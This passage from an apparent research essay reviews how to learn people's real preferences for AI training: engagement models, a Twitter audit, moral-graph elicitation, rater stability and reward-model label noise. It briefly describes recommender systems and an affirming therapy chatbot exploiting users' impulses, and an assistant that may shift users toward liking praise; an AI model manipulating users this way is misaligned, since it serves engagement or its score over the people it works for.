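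- **v** is the average value of an item to the long-run self, while it still has a use for more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. While the long-run self is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, the user would like to leave but can't do so until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs W. So

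expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The long-run self can foresee all this, so if the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't visit and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The platform now makes its content more "moreish," Kleinberg and colleagues' word for content that makes the impulsive self want one more item.

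| Chance that the impulsive self continues (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the long-run self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing rises as the benefit falls, until the user abruptly quits. Visits are longest, at ten items, when p is 5/6, and at that point the user gains nothing by visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the content that maximizes viewing leaves the user with zero net benefit.

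The platform could also have raised viewing to eight items by making the content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.875, users view eight items and gain 8, compared with 2 from the eight items in the table. Visit length is the same in both cases, so a platform that measures only that can't tell which kind of improvement it has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because an item that tempts the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose v rises with p as v = 2 + 0.8p, and the other numbers stay the same. The user's benefit then peaks at 6 when p = 0.5, compared with 5 at p = 0. But a platform that maximizes viewing would push p to about 0.9, where visits last nearly 14 items and the benefit is again zero.

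Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the long-run self's preferences are the person's real ones. They don't claim to derive this from behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why they couldn't. The long-run self also simplifies Frankfurt's account. It would rather spend the evening doing something else, but it need not have any opinion about the impulsive self's desires. Still, the guest who hopes the host will move the bowl has something very like a second-order volition, and the model shows why a record of how many chips the guest ate can't reveal it.

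### What it takes to steer the system

Users could ignore tempting content to try to teach the system what they wish they wanted. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how much foresight this takes. In the main case, the system can offer tempting content, which holds people's attention longer, or content that some users would find more rewarding. The user's rational side decides whether to engage, and the impulsive side decides for how long. The system tracks who engages with what, estimates each user's type, and offers the content that is predicted to hold that user's attention longest.

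A user who skips the tempting content gives up some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later. When enough other users really do like the tempting content, skipping it is worthwhile only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(rewarding) / (r(rewarding) − r(tempting))

Here r is the user's reward from each kind of content, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user cares about the next interaction compared with this one. The left side is roughly how many interactions ahead the user is looking. If the rewarding content is worth 1 and the tempting content 0.8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead. If the tempting content is worth 0.95, the user must look more than 20 ahead. Users who look less far ahead engage fully with the tempting content and their losses keep growing, while a more farsighted user takes a fixed loss only once.

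Shirali then gave users a button that takes a little effort to press and only signals that they don't want this kind of content. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, if the tempting content holds people twice as long and the effort of pressing the button is 0.1, the number of interactions falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because users can enjoy something and still object to it.

This is a mathematical result with no data from real users. It assumes that the system knows how each type of user behaves and that users fully control whether they engage. The guest with the chips doesn't have that control, so the real burden may be heavier. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation and delay progress. To change such a chatbot through behavior alone, people would have to stop talking to it when they most want comfort. A developer who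 cares about second-order preferences should let people state them directly.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between behavior and stated wishes on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension hid each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

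Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering. The tweets it chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the other side.

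But overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, though they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. So the conflict between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted was modest and appeared only on some subjects.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's timeline, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, the timeline contained much less of that hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

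The range of tweets was narrow. About half of each participant's twenty came from the engagement algorithm, and participants might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if there had been any. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The wording of the question matters more for choosing a target. Participants answered "Do you want to see tweets like this?", so their answers show what they wanted to see, not what they wished they wanted. Someone could say yes to an angry tweet and still wish they didn't want to see it. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but it doesn't show how far either differs from second-order preferences.

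### Asking which wants people endorse

The simplest way to learn a rater's second-order preferences is to ask. After a rater chooses between two replies, the developer can ask, "Are you happy for an assistant to act on that preference, or would you rather it acted on a different one?" Following Frankfurt, the question is about acting on a desire rather than having it. A rater can also answer "I don't mind," as would Frankfurt's "wanton," who doesn't care which desires he acts on. Developers shouldn't count that answer as an endorsement.

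Second-order preferences have to come from the user, because they are about that person's own preferences. A contractor can report their own weakness for flattery, but that is little evidence about anyone else's. Second-order preferences also suit individual settings better than a single reward model for everybody, because one café owner may be trying to depend less on praise while another is trying to worry less.

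In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof about planners and rewards, proposed a more elaborate method for turning a person's preferences into a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score. The method starts with *partial preferences*, the simple comparisons people make in their heads with everything else held equal. Some are about the world, and others, which Armstrong calls *meta-preferences*, are about the person's other preferences or how to combine them. The method weights each preference by its strength, and the meta-preferences can raise or lower the weights of the others.

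In a simplified example with invented numbers, the owner's desire for praise has a weight of 3 and the desire to hear about faults has a weight of 2. If a meta-preference against flattery halves the weight on praise, to 1.5, the assistant should mention the faults. If it reduces that weight by only a quarter, to 2.25, the desire for praise is still stronger. The second-order preference therefore influences the result but doesn't always decide it. This seems closer to how people treat their own ideals than a rule that the higher-order preference always prevails. But Armstrong offered a research plan, not a tested procedure, and the result depends on weights that someone would still have to measure.

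### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method that asks people which ways of choosing are wiser. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, asking "Can we talk intimately there?" reflects a value, while asking "Is it open?" serves only a practical purpose.

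The procedure has four steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask an assistant and says what the assistant should consider in its answer.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks about a choice they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of these things, which the participant can edit.
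3. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from choosing by one card to choosing by another. Participants read three of these and say whether the person became wiser.
4. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the wiser one, labeled with the context in which it applies. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to find the wisest value for a context. If some participants think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value D is wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

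They tried the procedure on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The deliberately divisive questions involved a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and a request to describe the weapons carried by the January 6 rioters. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

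Ninety-seven percent of participants reached a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder." About 89% felt well represented, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Participants who opened with more ideological statements were no less likely to say their card expressed what they cared about. A value called "Informed Autonomy," which came from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose toward the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand.

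They also checked whether the values would carry over to new questions. Participants endorsed cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. This may mean that the values generalize, but it may also mean that many cards are too general to fit one question better than another, which would be a problem for a method meant to give precise guidance.

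A more serious weakness of the votes is that participants may have been agreeing with a well-told story. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. To test this fairly, researchers could give other participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction and check whether they call that wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's bias. They also left training a model on the graph for later work, so the results show that people liked the process, but not that it produces a better assistant.

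A vote in the moral graph isn't quite a second-order preference, because it concerns a fictional person's growth rather than the voter's own wishes. It resembles one of Sen's rankings of rankings, made on somebody else's behalf. This is useful for a shared assistant, because voters can judge a way of choosing without revealing anything about themselves. But it can't show that a particular café owner wants help resisting praise.

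### Whether a wish about a want deserves special weight

Watson asked why anyone should care about their higher-order desires. They are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders." An addict who doesn't care which of his cravings wins might also not care which of his second-order desires wins. Appealing to third-order desires doesn't help, because the same question arises at every level.

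Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it by identifying *decisively* with a desire, which leaves no further question to settle. Watson called this arbitrary because the person merely declares the regress over. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles focused instead on whether a person identifies *wholeheartedly* with one side of a conflict among their desires. This is more useful in practice because a developer can at least ask people whether they feel torn about their own ideals.

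Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but see nothing good in doing it. People's values are the aims and principles they would defend "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment." Watson argues that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only afterwards want the desire for that action to prevail. Second-order volitions therefore come from value judgments and have no special authority of their own.

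Watson's argument seems right, but if second-order preferences usually come from a person's values, they are still evidence about those values. The developer then has to rule out other sources. Watson gives the example of someone who sees no reason to stay married but still recoils from divorce because of how they grew up. The café owner's wish not to enjoy praise might likewise come from a parent who thought compliments made children soft. A follow-up question, such as "What would be better if you didn't want this?", can help show whether the owner would defend the wish or merely inherited it. In the interviews used to build the moral graph, people answer a similar question about what good a rule is meant to protect.

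The regress matters less in practice than in theory. People can have third-order preferences. For example, the café owner might enjoy praise, wish they didn't, and also wish they were less hard on themselves about it. But few people have fifth-order preferences about the advice they get on running a café. A developer can ask one further question when the stakes justify it, and treat the matter as unsettled if the answer undermines the previous one. Armstrong's scheme needs no top level because it uses whatever preferences the person actually has and gives each a limited weight.

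The economist Robert Sugden and his coauthors Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux raised a different challenge in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticized economists who treat each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, with consistent preferences that we would find if we removed the errors. They saw no psychological reason to expect such preferences to exist. Suppose someone takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Perfect reasoning might not tell them which they "really" prefer, because logic doesn't forbid a preference that depends on the display.

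This is a good objection to the two-selves model, which just assumes that the long-run self has consistent preferences. It has less force against asking people what they endorse. Someone who says "I'd rather not be so easily swayed by the display" is expressing an attitude they actually have, so the developer need not assume a hidden rational self. But a questionnaire's layout can also change what people say they wish they wanted, if the way a counter is arranged can change what they want.

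### Ideals for show and ideals imposed

People may also describe ideals that make them look good. Anonymity reduces the incentive to impress others, but people can still be tempted to impress themselves. The Twitter audit offers slight reassurance. If participants had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they should have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but the timeline built from their answers kept those attacks at about the same rate.

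Asking people to give something up is a better check. The developer could offer the café owner a setting that makes the assistant blunt for a month and see whether the owner turns it on in private. Shirali's button works on the same principle, because an insincere user has little reason to make the effort. Turning the setting on is evidence of a real wish, but turning it off after a bad day may not be evidence against one, since the owner may be an unwilling addict who gave in to a desire they didn't want to have.

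The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. An assistant that withholds praise from someone who asks for it, on the ground that they would be better off not wanting it, treats an adult like a child. The usual defense, that the higher-order preference is the user's own and so nobody else is imposing anything, works only if the user stated that preference. It doesn't cover a preference that a developer guessed or inferred from what most people say they wish they wanted.

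Guesses are likely to reflect the guesser's own values. In experiments described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, people judged whether a desire that someone rejected was part of that person's true self. They said it wasn't if the desire was for something bad, but tended to say it was if the desire was for something good. A rater who thinks blunt criticism is good for people may therefore see a desire for it in every user, even those who reject it.

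Even a preference the user has stated can conflict with what they ask for later. Suppose a user sets the assistant to be blunt and then one night asks it for nothing but encouragement. If the assistant stays blunt, it overrules what the user wants now, but if it always gives way, the setting is pointless. Kleinberg and colleagues' party example suggests a compromise. The guest wanted the bowl moved, not locked away, and could still have walked across the room for more chips. Similarly, the assistant could mention the setting, ask whether the user wants to suspend it, and do as the user says. Stronger commitments, such as a waiting period before a change takes effect, are easier to defend if the user chose them in advance and can eventually get out of them.

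The method is least paternalistic when applied to tone, length and how often the assistant volunteers criticism. It is a poor justification for withholding facts such as the missing rent, especially when someone else, such as a partner putting in half the money, depends on the owner hearing them.

### Whether second-order preferences are more stable

This target is appealing largely because people's ideals seem to last longer than their cravings. Watson makes this plausible by describing desires that affect a person's judgment only while they are present, so that before and afterwards the person thinks the object isn't worth pursuing. If people report their second-order preferences when calm, their answers should vary less than their choices.

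Second-order preferences may also be less stable than ordinary choices. People choose between pleasant and useful things every day, but they rarely have to say which assistant reply they wish they preferred. They may make up an answer on the spot, and that answer could be more sensitive to wording than an ordinary choice. It can also depend on mood. The same person may want to become tougher in January and kinder to themselves in March.

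There seems to be no direct test, which would require asking the same people for both their preferences and their second-order preferences, on the same replies, on at least two occasions. The Twitter audit recorded what participants wanted at only one point in time, and Klingefjord and colleagues' results come from a single session that typically lasted 15 minutes. The models of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Shirali don't provide evidence either, because they assume that the long-run self's preferences are stable.

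If such a test found that second-order answers are more consistent, the developer would still need to know why. When a question has a respectable answer, such as whether they would like to read more and scroll less, people give that answer every time. An owner who has said for ten years that they want honest criticism may mean it, or may have learned that this is what serious people say.

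## Testing whether a rater's answer reflects a stable preference

If a rater prefers a response praising a café plan on Monday and one objecting to it on Friday, without learning anything new in between, they may have no stable preference to train on. Most preference datasets can't be used to detect this because each rater usually judges each comparison only once.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes two older ideas about unstable answers and applies them to RLHF. One comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*.

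The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question and setting make salient. This is called a *constructed preference*. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when rating them separately. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate," which mean the same thing.

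A developer can learn something from a constructed preference but nothing from a non-attitude. If the café rater was thinking about tone on Monday and money on Friday, both are real considerations, and the developer could ask about each separately. If the rater was comparing two nearly identical greetings and clicked one to get to the next screen, asking a better question would not help.

### Four ways to test an answer

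All four tests ask the same person for a second answer that should match the first if the preference is stable.

| Test | What a changed answer suggests | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison later | No preference, a weak one, or a slip | Raters who remember and repeat their first answer |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | The answer depends on the wording | Raters swayed by something both versions share |
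| Swap the order of the replies | The rater favors a position or isn't reading | Wavering that has nothing to do with position |
| Ask about related items | No settled view on the wider issue | A view that is coherent but mistaken |

The first test measures test–retest agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling job would cost about $250. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since a rater who matches their first answer on 16 of 20 items could have a true agreement rate from about 58% to 92%. Repeats within the same session also can't show whether a preference lasts until the next week.

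Rewording the question is harder because both versions must mean the same thing. Asking whether a reply is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion, so a rater with stable preferences can give different answers.

Developers can also change how raters record their answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four AI models at once, then rank the models and rate each one on a slider. People gave both judgments in the same sitting, but their top-ranked model was also their top-rated one only 68.8% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time.

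The effect of reply order is the easiest to test. If the software places the two replies at random and a rater still picks the left-hand one 70% of the time, the developer has found a bias without repeating any comparisons.

Answers to related items need the most interpretation. The café owner might want to hear about faults in a business plan but not in a poem. Those preferences look inconsistent until the owner explains that only the business plan could cost them their savings.

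### What 80% agreement can mean

Suppose raters answer a set of comparisons twice and give the same answer both times on 80% of them. At least two explanations fit this result.

In the first, raters have firm preferences on 60% of the items and toss a mental coin on the other 40%. Two coin tosses match half the time, so overall agreement is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

In the second, raters have a preference on every item but slip 11.3% of the time and click the other reply. Their two answers match if they slip both times or neither time:

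0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80

The developer needs to know whether raters sometimes misreport a preference or answer at random on items where they have none. If they misreport, asking three times and taking the majority raises the share of correct labels from 89% to about 96%. If they answer at random, the majority still produces a verdict on items where the rater has no preference. Even a perfect reward model could predict only 89% of new answers in the first case and 80% in the second.

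It takes four answers to tell the explanations apart, because a third adds no information beyond the pairwise agreement rate. Three answers to a two-way choice either all match or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains two mismatched pairs out of three. The pairwise agreement rate therefore determines how often all three match.

| Result | Coin toss on 40% of items | 11.3% slip rate on every item |
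|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 80% | 80% |
| Three answers all match | 70% | 70% |
| Four answers all match | 65% | 62% |
| Four answers split two to two | 15% | 6% |

If the developer only counts how often all four answers match, the difference between coin tosses and occasional slips is so small that it would take about 2,000 items to detect reliably. Counting two-two splits would take only about 70 items, because coin tosses produce them much more often than occasional slips do.

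Real raters probably do some of both, and some slip more than others. A single agreement rate can't reveal the mixture.

### What happens when people answer again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of the kind of comparison developers use. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply came from a model with access to personal information about them, and the other came from the same model without that access. Three days later, ten participants rejudged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

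They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. In the simple two-way model, this rate would result if they chose at random on 64% of items and consistently on the rest, or if they had a stable preference on every item but gave the opposite answer 20% of the time. Agreement was 74% when the first answer had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better."

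The researchers therefore kept only the "much better" answers for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. This is a lot to discard on the evidence of ten people. The gap between 74% and 59% comes from 46 and 29 comparisons and could easily be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The reward model then predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly. If the retest figure of 74% holds for these choices, the best possible accuracy is between 74%, if all the changed answers came from coin tosses, and 85%, if they all came from slips. The model may therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or have considerable room to improve.

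*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) collected far more answers from each person. It asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

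Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability averaged over 99% on three pairs with an obvious answer and 86 to 88% on three controversial pairs. This measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, so it tends to be higher than a retest rate. Allowing for differences between people, 86 to 88% means two of a person's answers to the same pair matched roughly 80% of the time.

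People varied too much for either simple explanation to be right for everyone. On each controversial pair, 15 to 23 people were in the most stable group, three or four were in the least stable, and the rest were in between. A developer who applied the average slip rate to everybody would misdescribe most of them.

On the controversial pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they gave their less usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to have caused the changes. This fits the assumption behind using response times in training, that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Answers were also less stable when a Bradley–Terry model of the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. That relationship is partly expected, because the model was trained on the same inconsistent answers, but it supports the idea that people waver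 when the choice is close.

A rater can change their answer as part of a stable policy. For example, someone who thinks two patients have equal claims might deliberately pick a different one each time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients won't be indifferent to the choice.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar requests and called a pair inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were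 inconsistent.

Neither figure measures how often people changed their minds. A language model scored how similar the requests were, and pairs had to score at least 0.90 in PRISM but only 0.70 in PluriHarms, which had no repeated items. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same request and the same reply. Almost all the others had different replies, which a rater may reasonably score differently.

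A robustness check in the same paper found a PRISM rate of about 55%, using the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The paper doesn't explain the increase. One likely reason is that the larger set matched requests and ignored the replies, so a rater who scored a good and a bad answer to the same question differently would count as inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged only three of them equivalent. In one of the other four pairs, the first request describes children tormenting a cat and the second asks for a much more graphic account of the cat's injuries, so a careful rater should score them differently.

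The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. On these, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Raters scored the first reactor request 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a difference between sabotage and greed that the researcher didn't.

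Ghafouri and colleagues hand-classified the type of instability in 44 PRISM cases where one rater gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four errors such as not reading the reply, and one real but unsettled view. In one case, a rater scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The labels depend heavily on what the conversation was about. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, as with a greeting. They reported that every case involving generic content was a non-attitude, which follows almost directly from the definition. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. They classified only inconsistent answers, so the 57% they labeled non-attitudes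 doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

Some of the 44 may not be retests. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), raters saw two replies from the same model at each later turn of a conversation. If the model produced the same text twice, a rater might have scored the copies differently in one sitting, perhaps because the interface continued the conversation with the higher-scoring reply.

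### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The raters they classed as more consistent gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If unstable raters are more lenient, their answers won't cancel out, and keeping those answers would make a system more permissive.

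The measure behind this result divides the variance of all of a rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. It isn't a retest either, so a rater who sees large differences between requests on one theme can look inconsistent without ever changing an answer.

Strict raters' scores also have less room to vary. Suppose two people agree perfectly on how five harmful requests compare, but one is 40 points stricter. The lenient one scores them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, with a variance of 200. Because the scale stops at 100, the strict one gives 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of 16. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for this if their scores are bunched together on every theme, but not if the strict rater still gives low scores to harmless requests, because then only the scores for harmful themes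 are bunched.

The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect, making lenient raters look consistent about harmless requests, so the net bias depends on the mix of raters and requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score, and the limits of the scale could explain part of it. Repeating identical requests that score near the middle of the scale would show how much they explain.

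The paper also doesn't explain how it calculated the 18.6% from its counts of changed verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't compare these results with random halves, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed from discarding any half of the raters. A developer who used this filter might mostly remove lenient raters while believing they were removing noise.

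### Missing a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from the data behind Anthropic's 2022 study. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," and they were asked to justify their choice. They could no longer see the two replies side by side.

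Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments found a similar rate when researchers swapped photographs of faces.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of the original choices were unstable. Someone can have a firm preference and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts they clicked, assume they clicked the wrong one, or decide not to object. In a questionnaire at the end, some people who hadn't objected to any swap described what had happened.

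The justifications also suggest that many of the original preferences survived. In 34.5% of the swaps, the person's reasons fit the reply they had first chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21%, they fit the swapped reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell. To test whether a choice was stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pair again and ask them to choose, which Wu leaves to future research.

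The result casts more doubt on written reasons than on the choices themselves. If people can sincerely defend a reply they rejected a moment ago, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that they meant what they clicked. The result also casts doubt on tests that show people their old answer and ask whether they agree. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 530 people reread a short statement they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though nearly half chose to edit it. Some may have agreed because the statement was presented as their own view.

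Wu also reversed some of the labels in the same data to measure how wrong labels affect reward models. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between chosen and rejected replies, while halving a larger model's gap took about 33%. Yet the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30%.

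The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, for a gap of 2.20. Reversing one label in six at random lowers the choice rate to

0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.77

and the gap to about 1.19. The gap has nearly halved, but A is still ahead. Random errors weaken the scores without changing the ranking until half the labels are wrong, so a developer who checks only accuracy may miss the damage. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the one trained with half its labels reversed did no better than choosing at random, according to a model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen replies still rose as it had more to choose from.

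The effect of errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is better evidence about a consistent bias on close calls, such as always preferring the longer or more flattering reply, than about wavering. Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, while a rater who chose at random would reverse only about half of them.

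### What to do with unstable answers

Developers have several options, and each suits a different cause of instability.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer | The rater couldn't judge or didn't read | Removing the close comparisons and the raters with unusual views |
| Give it less weight | Some raters slip more than others | Penalizing raters who had harder items |
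| Record a tie | The rater finds both replies equally good | Hiding a conflict between two strong considerations |
| Fix the question | Wording or an unclear criterion changes the answer | Steering raters toward the developer's own view |
| Model the variation | The developer has several answers per item | Treating a non-attitude as a weak preference |

Discarding unstable answers is the simplest option, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that close comparisons are the most informative about where a person's preference changes. Discarding an answer also leaves the reward model's scores to be inferred from other comparisons, and optimization may then exploit a difference that raters don't care about, whereas recording a tie pushes the two scores together. If the developer keeps two conflicting answers from a retest, the Bradley–Terry formula already treats them as a tie.

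Raters need separate buttons for "about the same" and "I can't judge." If a rater who knows nothing about reactors can't judge two answers about boron, recording a tie would wrongly train the reward model to score them as equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalizing raters for using it.

Instead of discarding unreliable raters, a developer can give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the training penalty by a reliability score. If that score is the rater's retest agreement, a rater who tosses a coin for every answer gets a weight of 0.5, because half their answers match by chance. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one gives the coin tosser a weight of zero and a rater with 80% agreement a weight of 0.6. The developer should also compare raters on the same items, because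 any rater looks reliable on easy ones.

Improving the question is usually the best response to constructed preferences. If a rater's answer to "Which is better?" is unstable, collecting separate labels for tone and accuracy, as Coyne suggested, may produce a stable answer for each. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar recommendation. A developer can check whether the change worked by repeating the retest.

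Modeling the variation keeps the most information. A reward model could estimate how often each rater makes a mistake and how likely each item is to get a random answer, but it needs at least four answers on some items to separate the two. It would also need reworded items, because repeating the same wording can't show how much the answer depends on that wording.

None of the studies above shows that any of these treatments produces a better trained system. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. A sensible developer would train one reward model with the chosen treatment and one without, then compare them on fresh judgments that include the difficult cases. If the comparison leaves out the answers the filter would have removed, the filter will almost certainly look successful.

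### A stable answer can still be the wrong one

A stable prejudice can pass all four tests. Suppose a rater thinks immigrants are bad at running businesses, and so always prefers the discouraging reply when the café owner's name sounds foreign and the encouraging reply otherwise. The rater makes the same choices a week later, when the replies are shown in the opposite order, when the developer rewords the question, and when the plans are for bakeries or bookshops.

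The developer could check whether the owner's name affects a rater's answer by changing only the name. This test works only because the developer has already decided that names shouldn't matter. If the developer changed the rent instead, a different answer would be a sign of good judgment. The developer therefore needs a normative assumption about which differences should affect an answer.

A rater's answers can be stable even when the rater misunderstands the question. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would give consistent answers on a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters to find out how they understand the question.

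A rater's answer can also change for the better. A rater who learns between Monday and Friday what shops on that street cost should switch from preferring the praise to preferring the objections, and a developer who discards the change would lose the better answer. A retest of considered judgments therefore has to give raters the same information both times, or record what they have learned since the first test.

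We can't decide whether to train on quick or considered judgments by testing for stability, because a person's quick answers and considered answers could each be stable and still differ.

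## Handling preferences that the trained system can change

An assistant may change what a rater wants, so a changed answer on a retest doesn't always mean that the rater is unsure or the question is poor. Suppose the café owner has used an assistant every day for three months and now prefers praise to objections. The owner may be unsure, may have changed for ordinary reasons, or may have been influenced by the assistant, which scores better with people who like praise.

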